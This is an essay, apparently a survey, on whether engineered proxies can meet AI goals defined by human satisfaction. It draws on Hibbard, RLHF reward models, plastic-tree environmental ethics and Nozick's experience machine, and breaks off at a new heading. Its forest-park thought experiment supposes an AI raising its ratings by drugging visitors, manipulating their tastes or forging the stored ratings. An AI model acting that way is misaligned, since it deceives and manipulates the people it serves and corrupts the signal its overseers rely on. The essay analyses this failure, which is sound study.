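# Whether engineered proxies can satisfy AI goals defined by human satisfaction

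## What does it mean to tell an AI to satisfy people?

Some proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) define a machine's goal by people's favourable responses, such as happiness, approval or high ratings. A goal based on people's responses, or on a record of them, is a satisfaction-based specification. Bill Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) contains an early and unusually explicit example. Hibbard proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Human happiness would reinforce the behaviour that led to it, and unhappiness would discourage it.

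Hibbard preferred this to fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. He argued that rules are ambiguous and worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them. He thought his own scheme could also go wrong if the machine's values were reduced to a single number such as average human happiness, because the deaths of unhappy people would raise the number and so reinforce whatever had caused them. He wanted machines to care about each person, as a mother loves each of her children. He also wanted them to act on predictions of future happiness, and suggested adding measures such as health and wealth.

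The obvious objection to telling an AI to satisfy people is that fakes could meet the goal. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) quotes two examples from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a drug that makes people euphoric and "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins".

People on the drug would feel wonderful, but nobody feels anything when a mannequin smiles. Whether either fake satisfies people depends on what "satisfy" means.

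### Three things called satisfaction

In philosophy, desire satisfaction means that what a person wants comes about, not that she feels satisfied. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* surveys the view that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. On the standard version, all that matters is whether the desired state of affairs occurs, and she need not know about it or feel anything. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) also warns readers not to mistake desire satisfaction for a feeling.

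Felt satisfaction is the experience of contentment or pleasure, whatever caused it. People can feel it without getting what they wanted. For example, Robert Nozick's imagined experience machine gives its user the experience of writing a great novel, even though the user hasn't written one.

The remaining sense, the one a computer can use, is the satisfaction signal. This is the measurable trace of an evaluative response, a reaction in which a person counts something as good. Smiles, ratings and clicks are signals. So are self-reports and daily questionnaires, which are how psychologists usually measure happiness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry.

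A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Heathwood retells, shows how satisfying a desire, feeling satisfied and producing a signal of satisfaction can occur separately. You meet a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly want him to recover. You never meet again, and he later recovers without your knowing. Your desire is satisfied, but you feel nothing and no instrument registers anything. Parfit thought it implausible that the recovery makes your life go better, and many desire theorists have tried to amend the theory to agree with him. In a second version, the stranger dies, but a letter falsely tells you that he is well, and you are delighted. You feel satisfied although your desire is not. In a third, the stranger dies and no letter arrives, but a hospital clerk who has to fill a quota of survey forms ticks "very satisfied" beside your name. The form then records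 satisfaction although your desire is unsatisfied and you feel no satisfaction.

Heathwood, in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, doesn't separate feelings and desires so sharply. He argues that pleasure is the subjective satisfaction of desire, so the best version of hedonism and the best version of desire satisfactionism are the same theory. But if "subjective" means that things seem to the person to be as she wants them, the false letter still gives her pleasure even though the stranger is dead. A designer therefore still has to choose whether a machine should aim to make people's desires seem satisfied or to actually satisfy them.

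Designers tend to end up targeting a signal of satisfaction rather than satisfaction itself, as economists did before them. Heathwood recounts that in 1920 A. C. Pigou held that welfare consists of states of consciousness but wanted something science could measure, so he approached them indirectly, through people's desires and the money they would pay. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself, which had the great advantage that choices can be observed.

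AI research inherited the habit of inferring what people value from what they choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the dominant practice in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values, treats preferences as an adequate stand-in for those values and infers the preferences from people's choices. The usual model allows for some noise by assuming that the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its expected utility to the chooser. Much work on recommender systems, the programs that pick the next video or article, likewise assumes that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this whole approach is mistaken, and not all current work follows it. For instance, *Positive Alignment* (2026) discusses theories of well-being based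 on happiness alongside theories based on desire, without choosing between them.

Hibbard's proposal uses more than one sense of satisfying people. He wanted machines that "want us to be happy and prosper", which is about people's lives and feelings, but he planned to install a recogniser of expressions. Hibbard's *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* restates the proposal as behaviour "positively reinforced by happy humans". That wording plainly excludes a mannequin, but the machine still needs some way to tell who is happy.

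### Rewards and human feedback

An AI agent is a program that takes actions, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the agent collects more reward over time.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The situation is the current temperature, and the available actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random. Over many attempts, heating a cold room earns more reward than heating a warm one, so the thermostat learns a sensible policy. In general, the agent maximises the expected value of the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂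 + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. That sum does not include the comfort of the people in the room. A real thermostat also measures temperature only through its sensor, so a candle near the sensor can earn the same reward as a warm room.

Engineers can write down a reward for temperature by hand. Nobody knows how to do that for a kind or helpful answer to a worried question. Developers therefore collect human judgements and train a second program, the reward model, to predict them. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Lambert breaks it into three steps:

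1. Developers train a language model on example questions and answers until it follows instructions.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The template is OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022. According to Lambert, it used about 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for the final stage.

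The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons, defines what the scores mean. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that a judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b)). Equal scores give A an even chance, a lead of one point gives it about a 73% chance, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. The score therefore ranks an answer against other answers but does not measure how pleased anyone was. A poor answer can score well above a worse one.

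Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", so developers limit how strongly the language model is optimized for it. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, and they tune the size of the penalty. Some developers use a fixed set of comparisons, while others, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, gather new ones during training, though good comparisons are expensive and slow to collect.

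RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the output, such as the answer to a mathematics problem, without relying on anyone's approval. Other methods learn directly from the pairwise comparisons, without a reward model. Several recent recipes train many specialist models, nine or more in the cases Lambert counts, and then merge their skills into one model. In some of these recipes, AI models supply judgements that people used to give. Lambert still assigns to human preferences the qualities that are hard to write down, above all style and tone. For those qualities, the training target is an indirect signal of satisfaction, because the reward model predicts the clicks that record people's reactions.

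The standard setup makes a simplification: it treats a single prompt and answer as a complete episode, and the answer has no effect on the next prompt. A language model trained this way can sway its judges only through the text it shows them. An agent that acts in the world over months or years can also change the conditions under which people judge, and the people themselves.

### The forest park

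Suppose an AI manages a forest park. Visitors press a button from one to five at the gate as they leave, and the AI's reward is the day's average rating. Suppose too that the AI has no say in who comes in. Otherwise, it could raise the average by turning away people who seemed to be in a bad mood, a mild version of Hibbard's worry about averages. Most visitors come to walk among living trees. The owners imagined that the AI would earn its ratings by tending the forest, and it can do so by clearing the paths, treating the sick trees, and leaving the birds alone.

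The AI could also get high ratings with a proxy, which is anything that scores well on the specification in place of what was intended. It might cut down the forest and put up plastic trunks, with scented air and recorded birdsong. If the visitors like the result, the plastic forest is a *surrogate object*, a proxy that draws a real response from people. Or the AI might let the trees die and change the visitors instead, by drugging the drinking fountains or by running years of advertising that teaches them to expect nothing better than a lawn and some shrubs. Each visitor is then an *altered evaluator*, someone who has been changed to respond favourably. Yudkowsky's euphoria drug works this way. Finally, the AI might rewrite the stored ratings or use mannequins at the gate to enter top ratings. This is a *forged signal*, which has no human response behind it.

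| What the AI does | Kind of proxy | Do visitors get what they want? | Do they feel satisfied? | Are the recorded ratings high? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tends the forest | None | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Builds an artificial forest | Surrogate object | Depends on what exactly they want | Yes, if the copy is good | Yes |
| Changes the visitors | Altered evaluator | By their new wants, perhaps | Yes | Yes |
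| Changes the ratings | Forged signal | The ratings make no difference to this | The ratings make no difference to this | Yes |

The ratings column cannot tell the proxies from good forestry, and if anything it favours them, since real forests have mud and wasps.

The column on wants leaves out some detail, because "I want to walk in a forest" doesn't specify what kind of forest would satisfy the speaker. In *Getting What You Want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) argue that a person can want something without having a desire that just any version of it would satisfy. Their example is Millie, who wants to drink milk and gets spoiled milk, which doesn't satisfy her desire. Plastic trees may likewise fail to satisfy a visitor who asked for trees. Or she may have wanted only shade and quiet, in which case the plastic trees give her what she wanted.

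With altered visitors the problem is worse, because the AI can satisfy desires that it created. Parfit imagined an offer of this sort, which Heathwood also discusses. Someone injects you with an addictive drug, so that you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which they promptly supply. If a good life is just the sum of satisfied desires, you should accept, but Parfit expected few people to do so. An AI that aimed at satisfying desires, and ignored feelings and ratings, could therefore still do well by altering its evaluators.

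A proxy can satisfy the person or the AI, and the two are easy to confuse. Visitors can be satisfied by getting what they want or by feeling content. The AI is satisfied only in the sense that an equation is satisfied by a number, which means that the condition in its specification holds and its reward is high, whether or not it has feelings. Either kind of satisfaction can occur without the other. A visitor who loves the old forest and leaves without pressing a button has had a perfect day but added nothing to the score. If the ratings are rewritten, the score can be perfect even when every visitor went home cold and cross.

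The artificial forest can satisfy both parties. The AI has built it without drugging anyone or falsifying ratings, and if a sign at the entrance discloses that the trees are plastic, the AI hasn't deceived anyone either. Anyone who still thinks the exchange is bad has to explain what the visitors have lost.

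## Is a perfect substitute as good if value lies in people's responses?

Someone who thinks forests are valuable whatever people feel about them has an easy explanation: the visitors have lost a forest. The loss is harder to explain if value comes from people. On a response-dependent view of value, being valuable consists in drawing certain responses from suitable people in suitable conditions. Philosophers often compare value with colour here. On one common account, a tomato is red because it looks red to people with ordinary eyesight in daylight, and in much the same way a view might be beautiful because it delights people who look at it attentively. If that is right, a good enough copy seems to be as valuable as the original:

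1. A thing's value consists in the favourable responses it draws from people.
2. An artificial environment can draw the same responses as a natural one.
3. So an artificial environment can have the same value as a natural one.
4. So replacing a natural environment with an artificial one of this kind loses nothing of value.

Experiments can partly settle the second step. We can assume for now that it holds, and even that the copy is undetectable, so no visitor ever finds out. The first step is less precise than it looks because it doesn't specify whose responses count, what those people know, when they respond, or what they are responding to.

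### Krieger's plastic trees

Krieger (1971) seriously defended this argument in *What's Wrong With Plastic Trees?*, which examined the reasons for preserving natural environments. It was first a Berkeley working paper and then a 1973 article in *Science*. Cameron (2007), in *What is wrong with plastic trees?*, describes the dispute Krieger entered. Conservationists wanted to slow the damage to nature by comparing the costs and benefits of different uses over time, while the newer ecology movement wanted to protect wilderness whatever the burden on present and future generations. Krieger thought the ecologists would have to compromise as they gained influence, and that both camps had neglected social justice. He also thought wilderness is partly a social construction, since people learn from their society which places to admire.

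In a passage that the legal scholar Laurence Tribe quotes in *When Values Conflict*, Krieger concluded from this that "conscious public choice can manipulate this learning", so that people come to want the environments that are cheap to provide. He thought plastic trees could give most people the feeling of experiencing nature, and he guessed that very little is wrong with them.

Krieger has a point, even though the proposal sounds sinister. For generations, people have learned to admire mountains from guidebooks, painters and park services. If that was acceptable, opponents of plastic trees need to explain why teaching people to like cheaper places would be wrong. Money that protects a remote valley for a few hikers could also pay for greenery where many poorer people live.

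Still, Krieger proposes both to build surrogate objects and to change how people respond to them. If the copies really drew the same responses as the originals, people would not need to be taught to value them. And once planners can choose the public's responses as well as its trees, they can aim for a public that loves forests or one that loves plastic. If value consists in responses, either public would be surrounded by valuable things, so planners could choose between them only on price.

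Cameron argues that plastic trees, or virtual ones today, would fail even by Krieger's own standard of social justice. That is plausible if richer people can still travel to real forests, because poorer people would then get the copies and be taught to like them.

Tribe had published an earlier version of his reply, *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees*, in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1974. He thought Krieger unusual only in saying openly what many people assumed, and pointed to the Astroturf that was replacing grass in football stadiums and around swimming pools. His main target was policy analysis that takes people's wants as given and looks for the best way to satisfy them. Under that method, anyone arguing to keep a wilderness has to identify a human want that would go unsatisfied without it. The argument gets weaker as engineers find other ways to satisfy that want. Someone who feels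 an obligation to the place itself has to restate it as a personal taste, such as a taste for scenery, before the analyst can count it, and a copy can easily satisfy that taste. Tribe also objected that our choices about the environment change what we want, so our wants can't serve as a fixed standard for judging them.

This explains well how a method based on preferences misses what some people care about, but it doesn't prove that anyone has an obligation to a valley. A defender of plastic trees could treat the feeling of obligation as one more response and ask which feature of the valley prompts it. If a copy can have that feature too, people should feel just as obliged to the copy. Opponents of substitution therefore need to identify a feature that no copy can have.

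### Forests and forgeries

A perfect copy of a place might still be worth less than the original because its history is different. Elliot, in *Faking Nature* (1982), imagines a company that wants to mine sand dunes for rutile, a titanium mineral, and promises to restore them afterwards. He uses the term "restoration thesis" for the claim that re-creating the dunes would make up for destroying them. Even if the company could restore every detail, he thinks something would be lost, because part of a wild place's value comes from how it came to exist.

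He supports this with examples from art. In one, you receive what looks like a Vermeer for your birthday, then learn that it is an exact replica of a Vermeer that no longer exists. You would be disappointed, and the giver couldn't console you by saying that the two paintings look the same. In another, you treasure a carved object until you discover that somebody committed murder to get the bone it is made from. The object hasn't changed, but you now think you were mistaken to value it as you did.

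Elliot then argues that you can lose something of value without ever finding out, as when a thief secretly swaps your Vermeer for a perfect replica. He makes the same point about forests by imagining John, a lover of wilderness, in three situations. In the first, a captor wires John to an experience machine that simulates a long hike. In the second, John walks through a plastic wilderness that he believes is real. In the third, he walks among real trees that people planted after a strip mine had destroyed the old forest, but he believes the place is pristine. Elliot thinks John gets less than he wanted in all three, though the replanted forest is worth incomparably more than the plastic one.

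In a later exchange, Elliot (1994) described the missing feature as the relational property of being naturally evolved. A relational property is one that a thing has because of its relation to something else, such as a book's being a first edition. A manufacturer could copy every leaf of a forest, but the copy would not be naturally evolved because it would have a different origin.

Scoville (2013), in *Historical Environmental Values*, uses a distinction from John O'Neill, Alan Holland and Andrew Light to explain what Elliot is rejecting. On an end-state view, a place is valuable because of properties such as complexity or diversity, however it came to have them, while on a historical view its past also matters. If only end states matter, Scoville points out, the remaining difficulties with a substitute are the practical ones of finding or making it. So denying the first step of the argument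 isn't enough to protect the original forest, because someone who thinks biodiversity is valuable regardless of human opinion still has no reason to object to a restored forest that contains just as much of it.

Katz (1993), in *Artefacts and Functions*, distinguishes artefacts from natural things more sharply, by whether they exist because people had purposes for them. On this view, a forest that people design and manage is an artefact, even if it looks like a wild forest, grows by the same ecological principles, and had no purpose except to replicate nature. Katz also extends to natural things Immanuel Kant's idea that we must not treat persons merely as means. He argues that because natural things exist independently of our projects, we can regard them as ends in themselves, and that managing them is a form of domination.

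A forest built to raise visitors' ratings would very clearly be an artefact. But Katz holds that once people intervene in a natural system, only an artefactual system remains. On that view, even good forestry, like clearing the paths and treating the sick trees in the forest park, would already have ended the park's naturalness. Elliot has a better answer to this case. He thinks what matters is a wilderness's causal continuity with its past, and that drawing a boundary around a national park doesn't break it.

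The comparison with forgery is imperfect, because we judge a painting partly by what the painter was trying to do, and nobody intended a wild forest. Elliot admits this, but he thinks knowledge and judgement shape how people see forests as well. He had long admired a stand of mountain ash, an Australian eucalyptus, but valued it less after he discovered that people had planted it to replace burnt forest, which explained why the trees were so uniform. Light's *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature* rejects the comparison and separates restorations that people use to justify damage from those that repair damage without justifying it. The charge of fakery fits the mining company but seems harsh on volunteers who replant a hillside that somebody else stripped.

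Natural history may also not be the only valuable kind of history. Scoville reports that O'Neill, Holland and Light think a place's human past can matter in the same way as its natural past. Scoville's own example is the crop diversity that indigenous and subsistence communities have maintained through their particular ways of using land. In *The Value of Technology Versus Nature*, Steyn (2023) argues that we ought to prefer technology's intrinsic value (its value for its own sake) to nature's. A reader who agrees with Steyn could accept that origins matter and still conclude that the plastic forest, as a feat of engineering, is the better of the two.

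The appeal to history works even against an undetectable copy, because keeping a secret doesn't change the past. But it seems to conflict with the argument's first step, that value lies in people's responses. If history counts whether or not anyone responds to it, value doesn't consist in responses. If history counts only because people care about it, it's unclear how it can matter where nobody knows what happened.

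### Approving of a forest because it is wild

A response theorist can point out that responses are about something. A visitor to an old forest may feel awe at trees that grew there without anyone's help. If a sign at the entrance tells her that the trees are plastic, she is responding to something manufactured, and her response will probably be different. Elliot thinks John would be disappointed and perhaps disgusted. So when the copy is disclosed, the second step of the argument is false for anyone who cares about wildness, though it may well be true for a visitor who only wanted shade.

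With the sign gone, John thinks the plastic gum trees are real, and his thrill at seeing them may feel exactly as it would in a living forest. If a thing's value consists in how people react when they encounter it, the undetectable copy is just as good.

Elliot (1996), in *Facts About Natural Values*, offers response theorists a better option with a form of subjectivism, the view that values depend on the attitudes of valuers. On this account, to have intrinsic value is to be something I would value if I contemplated it from my present attitudes, whether or not I ever encounter it. Elliot's example is the trilobites, sea creatures that died out long before there were people. A subjectivist can still say that trilobites had value, since he can think about their existence now and approve of it. In the same way, he can value the living things that will remain after every conscious creature has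 died out.

The same argument works for a forest. Suppose someone who loves wild places is told about two possible futures. In one, the forest keeps growing. In the other, a contractor replaces it overnight with a copy so good that nobody ever notices. Visitors react identically in both, but the person will probably approve of only the first. If that attitude determines value, the swap is a loss even though no visitor feels it. Elliot had already claimed in 1982 that his point about secret replacement holds whether values are subjective or objective, and the later paper helps to explain how it could. A subjectivist can treat a forest's natural evolution as a reason to value it just as firmly as an objectivist can.

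So an undetectable copy can be worse even if value depends entirely on people's attitudes, as long as the attitudes that count are about what is really there. I think this is the best reply to the numbered argument, but it protects only what people happen to care about. Elliot accepts that his subjectivism makes value relative. When Jill says wild nature has intrinsic value and Jack says it has none, they are reporting different attitudes and don't strictly contradict each other. If Jack has thought about the swap and doesn't mind, the contractor has destroyed no value by Jack's standards.

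### Preferences that survive reflection

Perhaps Jack hasn't thought hard enough. In *Environmental Ethics and Weak Anthropocentrism* (1984), the philosopher Bryan Norton distinguished felt preferences from considered ones. A felt preference is a desire or need that some experience can satisfy, at least for a while. A considered preference is one a person would express after careful deliberation, including judging that it fits a rationally adopted world view, with its scientific theories and its moral and aesthetic ideals. Strong anthropocentrism explains all value by the satisfaction of felt preferences. Norton's weak version also gives weight to considered preferences and the ideals behind them, so people can criticise their own wants without appealing to values independent of human beings.

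This helps with Krieger's plastic trees, since a person might enjoy them and still decide, on reflection, that a society should not replace its forests with them. It may not help with a secret copy. A visitor to a plastic forest could spend a year reflecting on all her ideals and conclude that she wants to protect this ancient forest. Reflection won't correct her belief that the forest is real if she has no evidence against it.

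The answer depends on whether a considered preference has to be an informed one. If it is only what someone would prefer after thinking hard about the information she has, the undetectable copy is as good as the original. If it is what she would prefer knowing all the relevant facts, the copy is worse for anyone who cares about wildness, because one of those facts is that the trees are plastic. Even if visitors can't detect the copy, a theorist can still ask what they would think if someone told them the truth.

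Elliot's carved bone is a reason to require that people know the facts. The owner may have thought carefully about the object for years, and she was still mistaken about it because she didn't know where the bone came from. But full information won't protect the forest if the visitors' attitudes have changed. Visitors who had drunk from the park's drugged fountains could read a complete history of the park, including the use of the drug, and still prefer lawns.

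### Judging by present attitudes

Attitudes can also shift without drugs or a plan like Krieger's. Feltrin (2026), in *When images outnumber encounters*, worries that AI-generated pictures of wildlife can change how people habitually perceive and feel, even when they know the pictures are artificial. If whatever people approved of at the time were good, such changes could never be for the worse.

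Some philosophers avoid this by "rigidifying" the theory, tying value to the responses people actually have now. Suppose a drug makes grass look red to everybody. If "red" means whatever looks red to people at the time, the grass has turned red. If it means whatever looks red to people as they actually are today, the grass is still green and people see its colour wrongly. Likewise, on a rigidified theory of value, a drug that makes everyone love lawns doesn't make lawns any better.

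Elliot uses much the same idea. He wants to say that wild nature would have had value even if he had grown up without any green values. He argues that he can say this because he judges that other life by his actual attitudes, and the values he would have had are corrupt by that standard.

Rigidifying solves the problem of the drugged fountains. The visitors as they are now would disapprove of trading the forest for a lawn, so the trade is a loss even if they would later applaud it. But rigidifying alone doesn't solve the problem of an undetectable copy, because nobody has altered the visitors, and with their present attitudes they would love the copy. The secret swap is bad under the rigidified theory only if the theory also counts their present attitudes to an accurate description of the swap.

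In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis doubted that rigidifying removes the worry. He observed that we might have been disposed to value very different things while using the word "value" exactly as we do. If Krieger's lessons succeed, and in fifty years everyone loves plastic trees and finds real ones messy, people then could rigidify too. They would say that plastic trees are valuable by the attitudes people actually have, and that their grandparents were mistaken to love forests. On Elliot's account, both generations would be speaking truly, because each is reporting its own attitudes. People today have a reason to stop the lessons, but no argument that people shaped by those lessons would have to accept.

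Fixing the standard at today's attitudes also looks wrong when people change for the better. Elliot mentions having once held "human chauvinist" values, and in *Faking Nature* he says that learning some ecology can turn a dull landscape into a compelling one. A rigidified theory can allow for such changes by counting how people are now disposed to respond to new facts. Someone who comes to love a bog by learning how it works is following dispositions she already had, unlike someone who comes to love plastic because of a drug. A long advertising campaign is harder to classify because it might both inform and manipulate people.

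### The demon who wants admiration

Another way to repair the first step is to say that value depends on the responses a thing merits, whether or not it gets them. According to fitting-attitude theories, for something to be valuable is for it to merit a favourable attitude. An admirable person, for example, is one whom it is fitting to admire. On this view, a park full of drugged visitors cheering at a lawn is no evidence that the lawn deserves their cheers.

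Philosophers often explain fittingness in terms of reasons, so that a person is admirable if there is reason to admire her. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss a difficulty for this view in *The Strike of the Demon* (2004). Suppose an evil demon will punish anyone who doesn't admire him. You have an excellent reason to admire him, but he isn't admirable. His threat seems to be the wrong kind of reason, and the theory needs a way to exclude it. Defining the right reasons as those that show the demon to be valuable would be circular, since the theory was supposed to explain what being valuable is.

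One suggestion is that the right kind of reason is a fact about the object, while the wrong kind is a fact about the benefits of having the attitude. But it is also a fact about the demon that he will punish people who don't admire him. Another suggestion is that the threat gives you no reason to admire him, only a reason to want to admire him and to make yourself do so if you can, perhaps by visiting a hypnotist. This has some appeal, because most people couldn't come to admire someone just by reminding themselves of his threats. Philosophers haven't settled on a solution.

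A park could copy the demon by offering free season tickets to everyone who sincerely loves its new lawn. The tickets would be a reason to love the lawn in the same bad sense, and the love of visitors who managed it would not be evidence of how good the lawn is. The drugged fountains differ slightly because they cause people to approve of the lawn without giving them any reason, good or bad. In both cases, the approval comes from something other than the lawn's merits.

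Like these people, the visitor to an undetectable copy is responding to merits that don't exist. She may have the right kind of reason in mind, that the trees have stood there for centuries, but it is false. Her awe is therefore unfitting, as gratitude would be toward a stranger you mistook for the person who saved your life. Her relief at finding shade is fitting, because the shade is real. On these grounds, a fitting-attitude theorist can say that the copy is worth less than the forest without calling it worthless, as long as a forest's natural history merits awe. A technology enthusiast might dispute that it does, and the theory doesn't settle who is right.

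It also gives up much of what made the original argument attractive. Park staff can count the visitors who look delighted and ask them to press a button. But faces and ratings don't show whether the delight is fitting, or what visitors would think of a secret swap if someone described it to them. Nobody can collect these facts at the gate, yet a response-dependent theory needs facts like them to distinguish the forest from an undetectable copy.

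Even then, the theory shows only that the copy is worth less than the forest. Elliot also claims that John himself loses out by visiting the plastic wilderness. That claim needs a separate argument, because John could be wrong about the value of the trees without his afternoon among them making his life any worse.

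## Is a desire satisfied when its object only seems to be there?

Elliot's hiker John spends a happy afternoon among plastic trees. Whether he is any worse off for it depends on what well-being is, that is, what makes a life good for the person living it. Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain affect well-being. If John enjoyed himself as much as he would have in a living forest, they have to say he lost nothing. Desire-satisfaction theorists can say he missed out if he wanted to walk in a real wilderness.

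Much of the argument between these two camps concerns an imaginary machine that provides the feeling of a good life without the life.

### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, supposes that neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain to give you any experience you want. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes on your head. If you couldn't think of enough good experiences, you could pick some from a large library that the operators had compiled from other people's lives.

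Before you enter, you know what the machine is and that the novel won't be real, and you choose the next two years of your life. Once in the tank, you don't know you are there, and you think everything is really happening. After two years you come out for ten minutes or ten hours, learn the truth again and choose the next two years. In a second version, from 1989, Nozick drops the breaks. You enter for the rest of your life and don't remember having done so. The change is useful because the breaks distract people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 9% of those who turned down the 1974 machine in a 2014 survey by the philosopher Dan Weijers gave reasons such as how depressing it would be to come out every two years.

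Nozick expects most readers to refuse to plug into the experience machine. He thinks we want to do things, not just experience doing them, and to be a certain sort of person. Someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. He thinks we may also want contact with something deeper than a world made by people. To fill these gaps, he imagines a transformation machine, which would turn you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, and a result machine, which would produce in the real world any result you would have brought about yourself. He finds even these disturbing because they would live our lives for us.

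The argument against hedonism is short. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for you.
2. Plugging in would not be best for you.
3. So hedonism is false.

The first premise seems safe because the machine can give you more pleasure than any ordinary life. Bramble thinks Nozick never argues for the second premise and relies on readers to find it obvious, which nearly everyone does. Bramble finds it highly intuitive too, although he considers himself one of hedonism's few living defenders.

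This argument is different from the claim that plugging in would be bad for us because we don't want to do it. Nozick rejected that reading in 1989, writing that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that this is why we desire it. Baber (2008) relies on the rejected reading in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, objecting that the thought experiment assumes a desire-satisfaction theory from the start and so can't be evidence for or against any account of well-being. On Bramble's interpretation, the question "Would you plug in?" only gets readers to notice what they already think about the second premise.

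### Why desire theories seem to escape

A woman who wants to write a novel doesn't just want it to seem that she has. If she enters the tank, she writes no novel, so her desire is unsatisfied however proud she feels. Nozick's 1989 text gives the more everyday example of a happy man who never finds out that his critics only pretend to admire his work, his wife has secret affairs and his children detest him. Nozick points out that this man takes pleasure in his family's love because he thinks it is real, so he wants the love itself.

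A desire theorist can say that the machine is bad for most people because it thwarts most of what they want, but only on the standard version of the theory. On the subjective version that Heathwood identifies with hedonism, the machine easily satisfies their desires.

Even the standard version of the desire theory has trouble with people who say they would happily plug into the experience machine. If all they want is certain experiences, the theory implies that the machine would be best for them. Bramble thinks this is the wrong answer, because we tend to feel that such people are making a mistake, and not just about their own preferences. He therefore suggests treating the machine as an objection to both hedonism and desire theories, which is closer to what Nozick intended. A desire theorist could reply that we are only projecting our own preference for reality onto people who don't share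 it. That reply is reasonable, but a hedonist can say much the same about everyone who recoils from the machine.

A desire theorist might also conclude that she should plug into the machine. Suppose a pill would replace all her present desires with one strong desire, to have pleasant experiences in the machine. If she takes the pill and plugs in, she gets everything she wants from then on. As with Parfit's addictive drug, a theory that simply adds up satisfied desires implies that she should accept, and so she should want to want the machine. She can avoid this conclusion by counting only the desires she has now, which the pill would thwart. But then it's hard to explain why it would be good for her to take up the cello at fifty and come to love it, since she has no desire to play it now.

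The machine in *The desire machine* (Forrester 2024) alters a person's desires until they match the world as it is. Nothing is simulated and every desire is satisfied, yet she becomes apathetic and, intuitively, no better off. Forrester also criticises attempts to deal with such cases by appealing to coherence among a person's desires. A desire theory can thus explain what is wrong with faking the novel, but it needs a further rule about which desires count to explain what is wrong with removing someone's wish to write one.

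### The case for feeling satisfied

Hedonism is attractive, as Bramble explains, because something that never affects your experiences doesn't seem to benefit or harm you. Many desire theorists are drawn to this idea too when they discount the recovery of Parfit's stranger. But if a cure you never learn about can't make your life better, it's odd that a fake you never detect should make it worse.

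Defenders of felt satisfaction then have to explain why most people refuse the machine. Some people refuse for unrelated reasons, such as worry that the machine will break down, queasiness about the electrodes, or children they can't leave. Nozick told readers to ignore such problems, but some don't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a third of the refusals in Weijers's survey seemed to disregard some part of the story. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, some failure of imagination affected 39% of the laypeople who chose reality and 46% of the philosophers.

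Attachment to the status quo is a more serious explanation, because it could affect even careful readers. People often prefer things as they are for no good reason, and Nozick asks them to give up the only life they know. Weijers (2011) argued that this bias explains the refusals better than any concern for reality does. In 1994, Adam Kolber had proposed testing this by telling people that they are already in the machine and asking if they want to get out. They should want to leave if they care about reality, but stay if they are just attached to what they have.

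Bramble replies that Nozick can accept all this about our choices. We can instead ask whether it would be best for somebody, perhaps a stranger, to be in a machine that works perfectly. Most people still think not. But whatever makes people afraid to plug in might also affect their judgement about the stranger, and hedonists have tried to undermine that judgement as well. Matthew Silverstein suggests that we learned to want contact with reality because wanting it tends to make people happy. Roger Crisp suggests that early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive and left more descendants. Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, adds that in the actual world people may get the most pleasure by treating things other than pleasure as ends in themselves. If so, caring about reality can be good for us even if hedonism is true.

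These explanations are plausible, but the same reasoning would cast doubt on many other judgements. Bramble asks how a desire for real achievements turns into the judgement that they are good for people in general, and which judgements about well-being would survive this treatment. Evolution and conditioning presumably also shaped our liking for pleasure and our belief that what we never notice can't hurt us.

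Another hedonist, Fred Feldman, accepts that the machine is a bad choice and changes the theory instead. On his truth-adjusted hedonism, a pleasure adds more to your well-being if the thing you are pleased about is true. A real novelist's pride therefore counts for more than the same pride in the tank. This means we can't judge how well someone's life is going from their feelings alone, and we would have to inspect the trees to find out how good John's afternoon was for him.

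### Could the things in the machine be real?

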